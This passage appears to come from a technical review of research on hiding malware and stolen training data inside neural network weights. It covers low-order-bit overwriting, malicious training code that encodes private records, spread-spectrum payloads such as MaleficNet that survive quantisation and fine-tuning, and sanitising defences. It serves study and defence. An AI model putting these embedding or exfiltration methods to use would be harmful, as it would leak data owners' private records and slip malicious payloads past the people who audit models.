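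The table compares the spare bits per 32-bit weight that three groups found in the same networks. Liu and colleagues measured theirs on ImageNet for StegoNet and allowed no loss of accuracy.

| Network | Liu and colleagues | Agrawal and colleagues | Mei and Stamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 21 | not tested | 24 |
| VGG16 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| ResNet-50 | 16 | not tested | 19 |
| DenseNet121 | not tested | 20 (retrained layers) | 18 |
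| InceptionV3 | not tested | 14 (pretrained layers), 25 (retrained layers) | 20 |

Most of these figures agree to within a few bits, despite the different tasks and criteria. InceptionV3 is an exception. Its pretrained layers came from ImageNet training in both studies, but they could lose 14 bits per weight when they fed a malware classifier and 20 when they classified photographs. That six-bit gap is a 64-fold difference in the error the network can tolerate. A capacity figure measured on one task therefore can't safely be applied to another.

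### Filling a model with malware

In *EvilModel* (2021), Wang, Liu and Cui put 36.9 MB of malware into a 178 MB AlexNet for about a 1% loss of accuracy, a result that later papers tend to quote. They picked units that contributed little to the output and overwrote their weights almost entirely, rather than spreading the data over the low-order bits of the whole model. They tested the model on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothes in ten classes, and AlexNet is far larger than that task requires. They reached 36.9 MB only after adding normalisation layers and retraining the altered model, compared with 26.8 MB without retraining.

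*EvilModel 2.0* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) is a more convincing follow-up. It tested 550 altered models, built from ten mainstream networks and 19 malware samples, on ImageNet. The share of the file that could be filled without hurting performance rose from 20.73% to 48.52%. The new method with the smallest effect replaces 16 bits, or half, of each weight, so 48.52% is close to its limit of 50%. Mei and Stamp found that even their least tolerant networks tolerated changes to 18 bits per weight, so the two results support each other.

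Wang and colleagues compare this with a limit of about 15% for StegoNet. The comparison overstates the improvement because the 15% comes from a technique that overwrites whole weights and retrains the rest of the model around them, developed for small, compressed networks. Liu and colleagues, who reported that figure, estimated far more room in ordinary FP32 networks, including 152 MB of spare space in AlexNet's 227 MB file, or two thirds.

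Liu and colleagues tested these estimates with 836 altered models, made from 13 networks and 16 malware samples. A 12.75 MB payload in the low-order bits of ResNet-50 (96 MB) lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 75.2% to 74.7%, which is within their testing error of about one point. The same payload lowered ResNet-18 (44 MB) from 70.7% to 61.3%, and GoogLeNet (27 MB) from 69.8% to 55.3%. They had estimated that GoogLeNet had 16 MB to spare, but even a 7 MB payload lowered its accuracy by nearly 12 points. Perhaps they overwrote many bits in some of the weights instead of a few bits in all of them. A capacity in megabytes is a useful guide only if the payload is spread across the weights in the same way as in the test that produced the figure.

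Compressed networks did much worse. MobileNet has 4.2 million weights at 8 bits each. A payload of 0.36 MB, about 9% of the file, cut its accuracy from 70.9% to 0.2%, where random guessing would score 0.1%. Retraining the other weights brought accuracy back to 71.2%, but with a 0.77 MB payload the retrained model reached only 54.4%, and with 3.35 MB it did no better than guessing. Liu and colleagues concluded that compression had removed the redundancy.

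That is the right general idea, but the size of the collapse is puzzling. A payload of 0.36 MB is less than one bit per weight, and changing only the last bit of an 8-bit weight alters it only slightly. Foundjem and colleagues calculate in *GrayShield* that an 8-bit weight can hold one or even two bits of payload with negligible loss of accuracy, though they did not test this. The collapse and the calculation are compatible if Liu and colleagues replaced several bits in each of a smaller number of weights. Neither paper shows how much an 8-bit model can hold when the payload is spread thinly and evenly across its weights.

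### Why there is so much slack

Weight files can hold more precision than the finished model needs, partly because training requires it. Training makes a huge number of tiny adjustments. If a weight of 0.25 should grow by 0.0001, FP32 can represent the result almost exactly, but the next value up in BF16 is about 0.25195, so the adjustment is lost to rounding. Developers therefore keep high-precision weights during training so that small changes can accumulate. The extra digits stay in the file after training unless someone removes them.

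Errors also partly cancel, because a unit adds up many products of weights and inputs, and random data makes some weights too large and others too small. If a unit adds 2,048 equal products, each with an independent random error of 10%, the sum is off by about 10% divided by the square root of 2,048, or 0.2%. Real units benefit less because their products are unequal and of mixed sign. A classifier also tolerates some error in its final scores, because its answer stays correct as long as the right class keeps the highest score.

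This protection depends on the errors being random. Raghapur and Stamp (2026), in *On the Effect of Bit-Level Parameter Perturbations*, cite an experiment in which Rakin and colleagues destroyed the accuracy of an 8-bit ResNet-18 by flipping 13 carefully chosen bits out of about 93 million. A network can therefore have room for megabytes of random data and still lose its accuracy to an attacker who knows which bits to flip. Raghapur and Stamp themselves tested a hidden Markov model, an older statistical model of sequences, that detects Android malware. Flipping the low-order bits of its stored probabilities did little damage until they had flipped more than 20 in each. In an 8-bit copy of the model, five chosen flips cut accuracy from 91.4% to 79.4%. Their LSTM, a small neural network, lost almost no accuracy until they had flipped 22 bits of each weight.

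Quantisation also relies on networks not needing the full precision of their weights. If a network works as well with 8-bit weights as with 32-bit ones, a sender can hide data in the other 24 bits until somebody quantises the file. Mei and Stamp measured how many bits of each weight they could wipe and then stored only the rest, which came to 8 bits for AlexNet and 13 or 14 for the ResNets. Foundjem and colleagues tested 8-bit rounding as one way of cleaning a suspect model, and found that it lowered accuracy by less than 0.2 points on average and left payload recovery at chance.

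Quantisation is only a rough guide to how much data weights can hide. Overwriting bits with random data typically produces about 1.4 times the error of rounding them away, so hiding data requires roughly half a bit more tolerance per weight. When quantising, developers can also adjust the scale factors to suit the weights and train the model further in the new format. Still, a successful 8-bit version is a quick sign that the 32-bit original has a great deal of spare room. Zhang's and Agrawal's groups both recommended storing weights in fewer bits as a security measure. Developers have largely done so since, mostly to save memory and computing time.

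### Transformers and the problem of small tests

Foundjem and colleagues ran the overwriting test on four transformers, which are closer to current models than AlexNet is. BERT and RoBERTa labelled sentences as positive or negative, and ViT and Swin classified CIFAR-10 images. The researchers hid two malware files, of 134 KB and 9 MB, at depths of 4, 8, 16, 19, 21 and 23 bits. Accuracy never fell by more than 0.78 points. The smaller file had no visible effect at any depth, and the larger one began to reduce accuracy at 19 bits.

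These results are weaker evidence about capacity than they seem, because the payloads were too small to fill the models. At 23 bits per weight, the 9 MB file needs about 3.2 million weights, under 4% of the 86 million in ViT, and the 134 KB file needs about 48,000. Damaging a few weights in every hundred harms a model much less than damaging all of them, so the experiment shows that these two files fit comfortably but not how a full payload would affect accuracy. When Mei and Stamp overwrote every weight, accuracy failed at 19 to 21 bits per weight in all but one of their networks.

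Each test used 512 examples, so one example equals 0.195 points and the worst loss, 0.78 points, was four examples. Foundjem and colleagues consider this resolution good enough to detect changes below 1% reliably, but fine resolution doesn't make up for a small sample. Even if no answers had changed in the test, the true share of changed answers could be as high as 0.6% (at 95% confidence). Foundjem and colleagues also ran each configuration with only one random seed. Larger tests have the same problem to a lesser degree. In Mei and Stamp's summary, VGG16 scored 1.1 points higher after compression than before it, a change as large as the loss they used to define capacity.

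Foundjem and colleagues also measured how far the weights moved, dividing the size of the total change by the size of the original weights. In the worst case the change was 0.07% at 16 bits, 0.54% at 19 and 8.5% at 23. They describe it as negligible up to 16 bits and growing rapidly after that. Sixteen bits is a reasonable cutoff because the change there is still tiny, but the data contain no natural boundary. If the error doubles with each bit, it should grow by a factor of 8 from 16 to 19 bits and 128 from 16 to 23, and the measured factors are about 7.6 and 120.

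### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy measures only whether the top answer was right. A model can become less confident, or start failing on unusual inputs, while its score on a standard test stays the same. Raghapur and Stamp cite work by Yu, Wang and Gao, who made small changes to a model's weights that preserved its accuracy on ordinary inputs but made it much easier to fool with adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered to cause mistakes. Overwriting weights with random data is not designed to create this weakness, but if it did, a plot of accuracy against bits overwritten would not show it.

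The limitation is worse for language models. A classifier makes one decision per example, but a language model picks each word based on the words it has already written, so a slightly different early choice can lead to a different answer. None of the experiments above tested long written answers. BERT and RoBERTa are language models in a sense, but they only chose between two labels.

The carriers are also small. The largest, Zhang's transformer, has 176 million weights, and Kimi K3 has about 16,000 times as many. Newer carriers are not necessarily larger, since the perceptron that Raghapur and Stamp tested in 2026 has about 36,000 weights. Wood and Stringer used real language models, including CodeLlama and gpt-oss, but they only reordered units, so their results don't show how much the weights' values can change before accuracy falls.

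A rough extrapolation to 16-bit models is still possible. Apart from AlexNet, Mei and Stamp's networks could lose 18 to 20 bits per weight. Conversion to BF16 removes 16 of those, which should leave two to four bits per weight for hidden data, or between an eighth and a quarter of the file. K2-Horizon, with 375 billion weights, would have room for at least 94 GB if it behaved the same way. It might not, since InceptionV3's limit ranged from 14 to 20 bits. If K2-Horizon's weights were as sensitive as InceptionV3's pretrained layers were in the malware task, conversion to BF16 would already have removed two bits too many.

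The success of 4-bit releases such as K2-Horizon's suggests that large language models are relatively tolerant of overwriting. But the 4-bit file has only one fraction bit per weight to overwrite. The closest thing to a direct test of hiding data in such a low-precision file is MobileNet at 8 bits, which failed with less than one bit of payload per weight.

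## Experiments in which training writes secrets into the model

The experiments so far altered models after training. Whoever writes the training code can instead make it hide information in the model during training. Song and colleagues described such a threat in 2017. In their scenario, the owner of private data runs a supplier's code in a sealed environment and releases the resulting model without knowing what is in it. The supplier sees neither the records nor the training run, and the platform erases all working data afterwards. Before releasing the model, the owner checks that its accuracy on the training examples is not suspiciously higher than on held-out examples.

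Companies already sold training in roughly this way. Marketplaces such as Algorithmia let developers charge for training programs without showing the code, and Algorithmia advised customers who worried about leaks to use only programs without internet access. Researchers had also proposed a cloud service in which a secret algorithm could train on another party's private data, reasoning that only the finished model could get out. Song and colleagues showed that the finished model could itself leak the data.

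### Four ways to write data into a model

The simplest way to hide data in a model is to overwrite the low-order bits of each weight. The code first trains the model normally, then replaces those bits with compressed, encrypted private data.

The code can also give training an extra goal, which nudges the weights to rise and fall in step with private data, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, while the model learns its task. An attacker who has the weights can rescale them to recover an approximate image. In the code, the extra goal resembles regularisation, a standard addition that discourages a model from fitting its training examples too closely.

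A similar nudge can control only the signs of the weights, with positive standing for 1 and negative for 0. This stores one bit per weight, though training usually leaves a few signs wrong.

These three methods require white-box access, but the remaining one needs only queries to the model. The code adds thousands of meaningless synthetic inputs to the training set and labels them so that the labels, read in order, encode private data. A network with spare capacity memorizes these labels. Later the supplier recreates the same inputs, submits them as ordinary queries and records the answers. Song and colleagues assumed that the model returned only its chosen label, without probabilities, which gives the attacker the least information.

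They tried all four methods on a network of about 460,000 weights that classifies faces as male or female. Without hidden data, the network was right 97.44% of the time. The private data were its training photographs, which they converted to grey images of 50 by 50 pixels.

| Method | Access needed | Faces recovered | Average error per pixel (0 to 255) | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
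| Low-order bits | Weights | Room for about 460, uncompressed | 0 | −0.11 |
| Weights correlated with pixels | Weights | 200 | 15.0 | −0.16 |
| Signs of weights | Weights | 25 | 0.15 | +0.01 |
| Memorised answers | Queries only | 17 | 11.4 | −0.50 |

Song and colleagues extracted the 17 faces from a model that gives one-bit answers. They reduced each pixel to 16 shades, or four bits, so a face of 2,500 pixels took 10,000 queries and all 17 took 170,000. Seventeen faces is a small share of the 57,000 training photographs, but 170,000 bits is about 21 KB, enough for the names and birth dates of several hundred patients. An attacker who only wants to know whether a particular person is in the data needs far fewer bits.

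Harder tasks left less room for hidden data. When the same kind of network had to recognise 530 different people, hiding 44 faces in memorised answers lowered accuracy by 3.7 points, and the sign method lowered it by 2.6 points at its most accurate setting. An owner could notice a loss of that size only by comparing the model with an honestly trained one, which an owner who depends on a supplier's code probably doesn't have.

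### The text classifier that leaked most of its corpus

Song and colleagues' largest leak came from a simple model that sorts messages from online discussion groups into 20 topics. The model gives every word a weight for every topic, so a vocabulary of 130,000 words makes 2.6 million weights. Overwriting 22 bits of each weight made room for 57 million bits, or about 7 MB, enough to hold a compressed copy of 70% of the training set of over 10,000 documents. One version of the classifier scored 80.60% with the stolen text inside it and 80.58% without it.

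The 70% figure is a poor guide to other models, because this classifier is nearly as big as its compressed training data. The classifier is a 10 MB file, and the whole corpus is about 22 MB of text, which compresses to less than half that size. With the same method, the image classifiers could carry between 0.3% and 2.5% of the raw size of their training sets.

The other methods stored text with more errors. For the sign method, Song and colleagues gave each word a 17-bit number, so one wrong sign produced an unrelated word. A film reviewer's remark about needing to have his head examined was decoded as "maybe need to enjoyed my head hippo". A reader could still follow most of the reviews. Error-correcting codes, which they did not try, would have removed many of the mistakes.

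Hiding the text in answers that the model memorised worked better. This method recovered the first 100 words of 79 documents almost perfectly from the discussion-group classifier, and accuracy fell by about 0.6 points. These attacks assumed that the attacker knew the exact vocabulary of the private documents. With a word list from public sources, the method still recovered about nine in ten words from the discussion groups, but on film reviews it failed as the amount of hidden text increased.

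### Compressing the records first

Two later designs hide much more data by storing compressed versions of the records. In *House of Cans*, by Pan, Zhang and colleagues, the attacker is an employee instead of an outside supplier, with access to confidential datasets and the job of training an unrelated model for publication. The employee trains several networks together. One does the official task, and each of the others learns to reproduce the records of one confidential dataset when given an agreed series of random inputs. All the networks draw their weights from one shared pool, so publishing the official model also publishes the pool. An accomplice outside the company who knows a few secret numbers and the designs of the hidden networks can rebuild those networks and regenerate the records.

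The carrier was a ResNet-18, a 43 MB image classifier with 11.7 million weights. It held 4,096 small photographs, 128 faces and 1,024 recordings of spoken commands, which lowered its accuracy by 0.84 points. The faces were nearly identical to the originals, scoring 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. The small photographs were visibly worse, at 0.856.

Pan and colleagues put these records at 184 MB, over four times the size of the 43 MB carrier. The hidden networks work as lossy compressors, but much of the difference comes from the way Pan and colleagues counted. They gave every colour value and every sound sample 32 bits, although digital photographs normally use 8 bits per colour value and these recordings use 16 bits per sample. At those sizes, the records come to about 62 MB, and ordinary image compression would make the pictures several times smaller still.

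The same counting understates the capacity of the older methods. Pan and colleagues estimate that 16 low-order bits per weight would hold 38 faces in this carrier, at 588 KB per face. A JPEG of a face with the same dimensions might take 20 KB, so over a thousand would fit, about as many as their own method carried (1,024) before the quality began to fall. At 32,768 faces the similarity dropped to about 0.6, though they say the people were still clearly recognisable.

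Li, Ayache and Delingette (2025), in *Data Exfiltration by Compression Attack*, tested a way to steal medical scans by compressing them. Hospitals pool scans in protected stores called data lakes. Outside researchers log in remotely, train models there and ask permission to export them. The attacker is one of these researchers or someone using a stolen login. The attacker compresses scans with a neural network and puts the compressed files into the model to be exported, either in the low-order bits of its weights or as an extra entry in the checkpoint.

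Li and colleagues compressed abdominal CT scans to about a sixty-seventh of the size a standard lossless program achieves, and brain MRI scans to about an eighth. The gain was smaller for MRI scans because they have large blank backgrounds, which the lossless program already compresses well. Li and colleagues estimate that an exported 300 MB model could carry at least 100 scans, whereas 100 raw CT scans would take up about 5 GB. The recovered scans scored around 0.996 for similarity to the originals. A new model trained only on the recovered scans also did well at outlining livers and brain tumours, so the copies kept the features that make the data valuable.

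The attacker in this study has to bring a compressor into the data lake or train one there. A compressor that Li and colleagues trained elsewhere, on similar public scans, blurred fine details. One they trained inside the lake kept tumours sharper, but the attacker then has to export its decompressor along with the model, which makes the export larger and gives the data owner more to find.

### Spare capacity as a storage channel

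In *Co(ve)rtex*, Al Mamun, Zaree and colleagues (2023) studied how much data a model can store as memorised answers. They compared the model to a memory chip, with each synthetic input as an address and the label the model learned for it as the value stored there. Their main changes to Song and colleagues' method were to repeat the addresses that the model had trouble learning, and to add computer-generated examples of the official task to keep the hidden data from degrading the model's performance on that task.

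They estimated the spare capacity by removing weights until accuracy fell. A ResNet-50 that reads handwritten digits could lose up to 95% of its 23.5 million weights with almost no effect. An attacker who could write directly into those weights could store about 89 MB. They stored far less when they worked through training examples and queries. In a ResNet-50 that classifies photographs, a harder task, they stored 900,000 random digits, or about 300 KB. Much of the spare capacity is therefore unavailable to an attacker with only black-box access, partly because the network also has to learn which address goes with which value.

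With a payload of 900,000 digits, the model's accuracy was 88.2%, compared with about 94.6% for the clean model. Al Mamun and colleagues describe this as good, but the drop of six points is well above the 1% that most of the overwriting experiments allowed. Smaller payloads did less harm. When the team hid nine face images, they recovered 99.9% of the data correctly, and the model lost less than one point of accuracy.

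They also point out that anyone who looks at the training set can spot the synthetic inputs, since nearly blank images with a few coloured pixels look nothing like photographs of cats and lorries. Simple statistical tests separated the two groups. When they instead marked ordinary images with small patterns, the same tests no longer worked, but the capacity fell to about 28,000 digits, or 10 KB, with a loss of 0.9 points. That is about a thirtieth of the headline capacity.

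In their one test on a language model, Al Mamun and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT model with 117 million weights on 3 GB of text mixed with a 4 MB message. The model returned 96.3% of the hidden strings correctly, and its ability to predict ordinary text barely changed. The message amounts to about a quarter of a bit per weight. That rate may not hold for models thousands of times larger, but this test is the closest evidence in these studies on whether a language model can carry a payload that someone reads through queries.

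### GradLock and its user test

*Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (Kim, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) presents GradLock, which reverses the usual order by writing private images into part of the model's final layers before training starts. The training code then keeps those weights fixed, and the rest of the network learns to compensate for them. Kim and colleagues designed GradLock to survive the compression that often follows training.

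Kim and colleagues hid 100 colour images of 64 by 64 pixels in each of several networks, including two vision transformers, and recovered them almost perfectly. In a test of capacity, making room for 146 images lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, and making room for 246 lowered it by 0.9. The method stores images inefficiently, because each 8-bit colour value occupies a 32-bit weight. It also needs wide final layers, which Kim and colleagues built into their models. Some designs with narrow final layers lost more than seven points of accuracy.

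Their study is unusual because it also tested people. They gave 30 final-year software engineering students a course project to train a classifier that finds one person's face in a large set of images. The code they handed out contained GradLock, disguised as a routine set-up step. The students could program and had taken a basic AI course, but they were not security specialists, and their grades depended mainly on how well the classifier performed. Five students tried to inspect the code, and one identified the malicious part with the help of an AI code reviewer.

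Kim and colleagues also report a figure of 93.3% (28 students), which they describe variously as the share who failed to detect the malicious code, the share who ran the code without examining or changing it, and, in the appendix, the share who submitted the compromised model. The first two descriptions don't fit the other results, because 29 students failed to detect the code and at most 25 can have run it without examining it. The appendix's description is the most likely to be correct.

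The test probably overstates how careless professionals would be. Students have good reason to trust code that their own course supplies, and nobody had asked them to check it for leaks. With only 30 people, one success is also consistent with a true detection rate as high as 17%. Still, four of the five students who tried missed the leak, and the result matters for Song and colleagues' threat, which depends on the owner not reading the code.

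### A second working network

The hidden payload can also be the ability to perform a task. Guo and colleagues proved a theorem about finding a network hidden behind a secret shuffle, and they also measured how well such a network works. They imagine an industrial spy who hides a company's proprietary model inside a harmless one that the company is about to release.

Guo and colleagues used a ResNet-50 with 25.6 million weights as the carrier. The four tasks were classifying CIFAR-10 photographs, CIFAR-100 photographs, house numbers and German traffic signs. They trained every pair of tasks together, then all four at once, and averaged five runs of each combination.

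| Task | Accuracy alone | Lowest accuracy when paired | Accuracy with all four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.45% | 94.00% | 93.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.14% | 75.15% | 74.89% |
| House numbers | 97.94% | 97.74% | 97.73% |
| Traffic signs | 97.61% | 97.25% | 97.52% |

The hidden network worked about as well as one that had the weights to itself. The models in the table store the extra set of running averages that can reveal the hidden network. Without them, accuracy still fell by less than one point when two tasks shared the weights, but it fell by 3.3 points on CIFAR-10 with four tasks. Guo and colleagues also fitted ten networks for the same task into one set of weights, and their accuracy fell by an average of 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.9 on CIFAR-100.

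The spy can't copy a finished model into a carrier this way, because the two networks have to learn together. The spy therefore needs the secret task's training data and enough computing power to train both. That is easy for a small image classifier. For a language model that takes thousands of chips to train, a spy would need control of the training run, and someone with that much control could probably steal the model in an easier way.

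### Deliberate writing and ordinary memorisation

Honestly trained models also leak information about their training data, but nobody chooses what leaks. Some models, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers, store training examples by design, and language models memorise some passages, especially repeated ones. An outsider can sometimes work out whether a particular record was in the training set, because models tend to do better on examples they have seen.

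Song and colleagues compare the difference to that between side channels and covert channels in computer security. A side channel leaks information by accident, as when a machine's power use reveals what it is calculating. In a covert channel, an insider sends a message on purpose. The person who writes data into a model chooses which records to store, how to protect them against errors and how to read them back.

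For comparison, Kim and colleagues ran three established attacks that try to reconstruct training images from an untampered model, and they helped the attacks by training the image generator on the private data itself. On handwritten digits, the reconstructions scored about 0.5 for similarity to the originals. On celebrity faces, they scored between 0.05 and 0.21 and often showed a generic face instead of the targeted person. The images that Kim and colleagues had written into the weights scored 1.000. Reading them took under a second, while the slowest reconstruction took 49 hours.

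Removing duplicates from the training text reduces accidental memorisation, but it doesn't stop a program that stores records on purpose. Training methods that mathematically limit how much a model can reveal about any one record would help, but only if the owner knows that the code uses them, because someone who supplies malicious code can leave them out.

### How realistic the access is

Each design requires the attacker to control some part of training and to have access to the model afterwards. None of these studies documents a real theft, and all use public datasets in place of secrets.

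The data-lake case is the most convincing because the outside researcher has permission to be there, writes the training code and has an ordinary reason to ask for the model. The owner wants to let useful models out, and Li and colleagues note that the people who built the models often won't accept a ban on exporting them. Kim and colleagues point to similar arrangements in health research and public data programmes, where auditors check outgoing files for copied records but do not examine what a model's weights contain.

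An owner who downloads a training tool is also a plausible victim, since developers routinely reuse one another's code. But the attacker has to wait for someone with valuable data to use the tool and publish the model, and then has to notice. Large AI laboratories have less to fear from outside suppliers because they write much of their own training code. An insider like the one in *House of Cans* is still a worry, although that person needs both the confidential data and the job of training a model for release.

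Extracting data through queries alone is slow. At 1,000 queries a day, reading Song and colleagues' 17 faces would take almost six months. Encoding the faces also leaves evidence in the training set, which had three synthetic inputs for every real photograph. An owner who counted the training examples would have found four times as many as expected.

### What the authors propose

Song and colleagues tell data owners to demand the training code and understand it, but doubt that reading it is enough, because the malicious parts resemble standard techniques. Li and colleagues add that review takes time and expertise that a hospital may lack. The user test supports both doubts, but the only student who found the hidden code used an automated reviewer. Such tools are cheap, and an owner could run one on every outside component, even without suspecting any of them.

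Song and colleagues suggest that the owner overwrite the low-order bits of the weights with random noise before release, much as GrayShield later did. This doesn't remove data stored in the signs of weights, in memorised answers or in weights that a program has fixed in place. An audit of the training set catches the cruder forms of memorised answers, but only if the auditor sees the examples the model actually trained on. If the training code adds its own examples during training, they won't appear in the files the owner supplied.

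Li and colleagues tested adding noise to all the weights. The noise ruined their compact files, but a bulkier encoding withstood as much noise as the medical model could. That encoding cut the number of CT scans that could be stolen about 40-fold, to only four in a 626 MB model. The researchers prefer to have the data owner run the last stage of training. The owner reads the part of the code that defines the model's goals, fine-tunes the model and refuses to release it if any weights have not changed. This should destroy fragile compressed files. It is less certain to work against GradLock, because a weight can change without losing what it stores, and Kim and colleagues' images were still recognisable after fine-tuning.

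Other proposals limit what the code or the employee can access. Pan and colleagues warn companies against giving staff unnecessary access to internal datasets, even when the data never leave the local network. Li and colleagues want data lakes to vet their users, require more than a password for login and check any model that a user brings in, since an imported compressor makes their attack much easier. Song and colleagues would limit the model itself to learning only what its task requires, but they leave open how to define that limit precisely or certify that a training program respects it.

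## Experiments on whether hidden data survives changes to the model

In most experiments, the researchers read the payload back from the same file they had written it to. Real checkpoints often change before anyone could read the payload. People who download a model fine-tune it for their own task, prune it (set the least useful weights to zero), quantise it to fit on a smaller computer or convert it to another number format. Developers do many of the same things before release. If an employee hides customer records in a model and the release team then converts the file to 4 bits, the conversion may destroy the records.

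A tiny change to a weight is enough to ruin data hidden in its low-order bits. If fine-tuning moves a weight of 0.25 by 0.00001, the weight changes by only 0.004%, but that is about 335 times the smallest step FP32 can represent at that size, so the last eight bits are scrambled. To test whether a payload survives, researchers hide it, alter the model as an ordinary user might, and count the bits that come back wrong. If half are wrong, none of the payload has survived, because random guessing would do as well.

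### Spreading each bit over many weights

MaleficNet is robust because it uses a 1950s military radio technique. It spreads each bit over many weights, changing each one slightly up or down according to a noise-like pattern that the sender and receiver share. To read the bit, the receiver multiplies the weights by the same pattern and sums the results. The small changes add up, while the weights' original values, some positive and some negative, mostly cancel out.

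If one hidden bit is spread over 10,000 weights, and each is changed by a tenth of the size of a typical weight, the changes add up to 1,000 typical weights. The original weights add up to only about 100, because random sums grow with the square root of the number of terms. The bit is therefore ten times stronger than the background, although no single weight reveals it. If fine-tuning then adds random errors half the size of the changes, those errors add up to only about 5.

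This robustness reduces capacity. Overwriting can store several bits in each weight, whereas this example uses 10,000 weights for one bit. Many bits can share the same weights if each has its own pattern, which recovers some of the capacity. But each added bit is noise for the others and disturbs the model a little more.

MaleficNet also adds error correction, which takes up more space. A simple example is the Hamming code, which adds three check bits to every four message bits. If any one of the seven bits flips, the receiver can use the check bits to find it and flip it back. MaleficNet uses a more efficient family of codes that works well on long messages.

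Hitaj, Pagnotta and colleagues (2024), in *Do You Trust Your Model?*, tested an updated version of MaleficNet on image, text and audio networks, with payloads of up to megabytes. They report that the payload survived fine-tuning and pruning, and that the method still worked when the weights were stored in 16 bits. They also tested federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on their own data and a server combines their changes, and found that a single malicious participant could plant a payload in one round. Gilkarov and Dubin (2025), in *NeuPerm*, point out that the MaleficNet team expected quantisation to work as a countermeasure but did not show that it did.

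An independent test largely supports the claims about fine-tuning and pruning. In *Defending against Stegomalware in Deep Neural Networks with Permutation Symmetry*, Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues (2025) hid files of 100 bytes, 1 KB and 10 KB in five sizes of ResNet, an image classifier. Retraining for up to 50 passes through the data destroyed the hidden file in only one of 20 cases. Pruning half the weights never destroyed it, and reduced the network's accuracy by at most 3% of its original value. Pruning three quarters of the weights destroyed the file in the three largest networks, which also lost 21% to 24% of their accuracy. ResNet-18, the smallest, still held its file with 95% of its weights set to zero, but had lost 78% of its accuracy.

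The payloads in this test were small, which favours survival. Even with the 10 KB file, ResNet-18 had about 140 weights for each bit of the payload. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues also suggest that retraining a network for some new tasks might destroy the payload, but did not test this.

### Quantisation of language models

*MEASER* contains the broadest survival tests on language models. The team used four open models with 4 to 13 billion weights and 12 malware files totalling 6.65 MB. They altered the models in six ways that ordinary users do. Four were quantisation methods, one producing 8-bit weights and three producing 4-bit. The other two were forms of fine-tuning that take little compute. LoRA trains a small set of adjustments to the existing weights, and the team made sure these covered the weights holding the payload. P-tuning trains extra inputs for the model.

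The table gives the share of payload bits that came back wrong, as a range across the four models.

| Where the payload was | 8-bit quantisation | 4-bit quantisation | LoRA | P-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-order bits | 46–49% | 49–50% | 49–50% | 0% |
| High-order bits | 9–12% | 40–48% | 25–38% | 0% |
| Spread over many weights with error correction (two methods, including MaleficNet) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

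Quantisation discards the low-order bits, so recovery of payloads stored there fell to about chance. P-tuning harmed no payloads because it does not change the weights. The bottom row shows that MaleficNet survived quantisation even at 4 bits, although Gilkarov and Dubin had regarded quantisation as the one established step that would probably defeat it. Rounding errors are roughly random, so they cancel out over many weights much as the weights' ordinary values do.

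Converting a model to 4 bits therefore removes payloads hidden without protection, but it does not reliably clean a file. The tests do not show how much data a sender could protect in this way, because all 12 files together are less than a thousandth the size of the smallest model (7.5 GB), which leaves plenty of room for redundancy.

### Removing payloads by overwriting, rounding and noise

A defender can also change a model to destroy any data that might be hidden in it. *Disarming Steganography Attacks Inside Neural Network Models* (Dubin, 2023) takes this idea from the handling of office documents. Some organisations take apart every incoming Word or PDF file, suspicious or not, and rebuild it without the parts that could hide code. Dubin applied the idea to seven image classifiers, either by replacing some bits of each weight with random ones or by rounding the weights to 8 bits.

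Replacing up to ten bits per weight, or rounding weights to 8 bits, changed the accuracy of six classifiers by less than 0.05 percentage points. The seventh, VGG19, scored about 70.1% after every one of these treatments, and also when Dubin had only hidden a file in the lowest four bits of its weights. Its reported starting accuracy of 74.2% is therefore probably wrong, though Dubin took the apparent drop to mean that VGG19 was unusually fragile. Replacing all 23 fraction bits severely reduced every network's accuracy, and took ResNet-101 from 75.8% to 4.4%.

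Dubin reports that the milder methods prevented 100% of the attacks, meaning that nobody could extract the malware afterwards. This test is easy to pass, because one wrong bit can stop a program from running. If a defender replaces one payload bit in four with a random value, about half of the replacements match the original bits, so about 87.5% of the payload is still correct even though the malware would not run.

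Foundjem and colleagues used a stricter test, counting the bits that survived. They compared their tool GrayShield with six other defences on the four transformers and two malware files from their overwriting experiments, with the payload hidden in the last 19 bits of each weight.

| Defence | Reduction in recovery, in points | Payload bits still correct | Time per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GrayShield (overwrites with a varying pattern) | 49.7 ± 0.5 | 50.3% | 0.05 s |
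| Overwriting with one fixed pattern | 50.0 ± 2.6 | 50.0% | 0.04 s |
| Rounding to 8 bits | 49.9 ± 0.4 | 50.1% | 0.9 s |
| Fine-tuning on 256 clean examples | 45.3 ± 1.1 | 54.7% | 13.2 s |
| Random noise | 31.5 ± 15.1 | 68.5% | 0.6 s |
| Changing selected weights | 10.0 ± 1.5 | 90.0% | 1.5 s |
| Flipping random bits | 2.7 ± 3.7 | 97.3% | 2.6 s |

The target is a 50-point reduction, which lowers recovery from nearly 100% to the 50% expected from guessing. A larger reduction would be worse, because most bits would be flipped and the receiver could recover most of the data by flipping every bit.

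Random noise left about 69% of the bits correct on average. If the errors fall at random, a sender who planned for damage could still get through usable information about a tenth as long as the payload. The 15-point spread overstates how erratic the effect of noise is, because the average combines several noise strengths, including zero. In a second set of runs without the zero-noise setting, noise cut recovery by 38 ± 6 points, leaving about 62% of the bits correct.

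Adding noise fails to destroy the hidden data because it scrambles only the bits that represent values smaller than the noise. Noise of about 0.0001 added to a weight of 0.05 scrambles roughly the lowest 15 of the 19 payload bits and leaves the top four mostly intact. Stronger noise scrambles those four too, but it also harms the model. When Gilkarov and Dubin raised the noise from 0.0001 to 0.001, ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 80.8% to 48.8%. Defeating MaleficNet took noise of 0.1, which reduced the network's accuracy to chance.

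Foundjem and colleagues argue for GrayShield over the fixed pattern partly because its results vary less. This matters little for security, because a complete overwrite erases the old bits whatever pattern replaces them. The fixed pattern's results probably vary more because some payloads contain unequal numbers of zeros and ones, and so match the pattern more or less often by chance. Accuracy does not distinguish the defences either, since all seven changed it by less than half a percentage point in tests where a single example counted for 0.2 points.

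The comparison covers only payloads in the low-order bits. In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) report a kind of payload that survives fine-tuning, pruning and the resetting of low-order bits.

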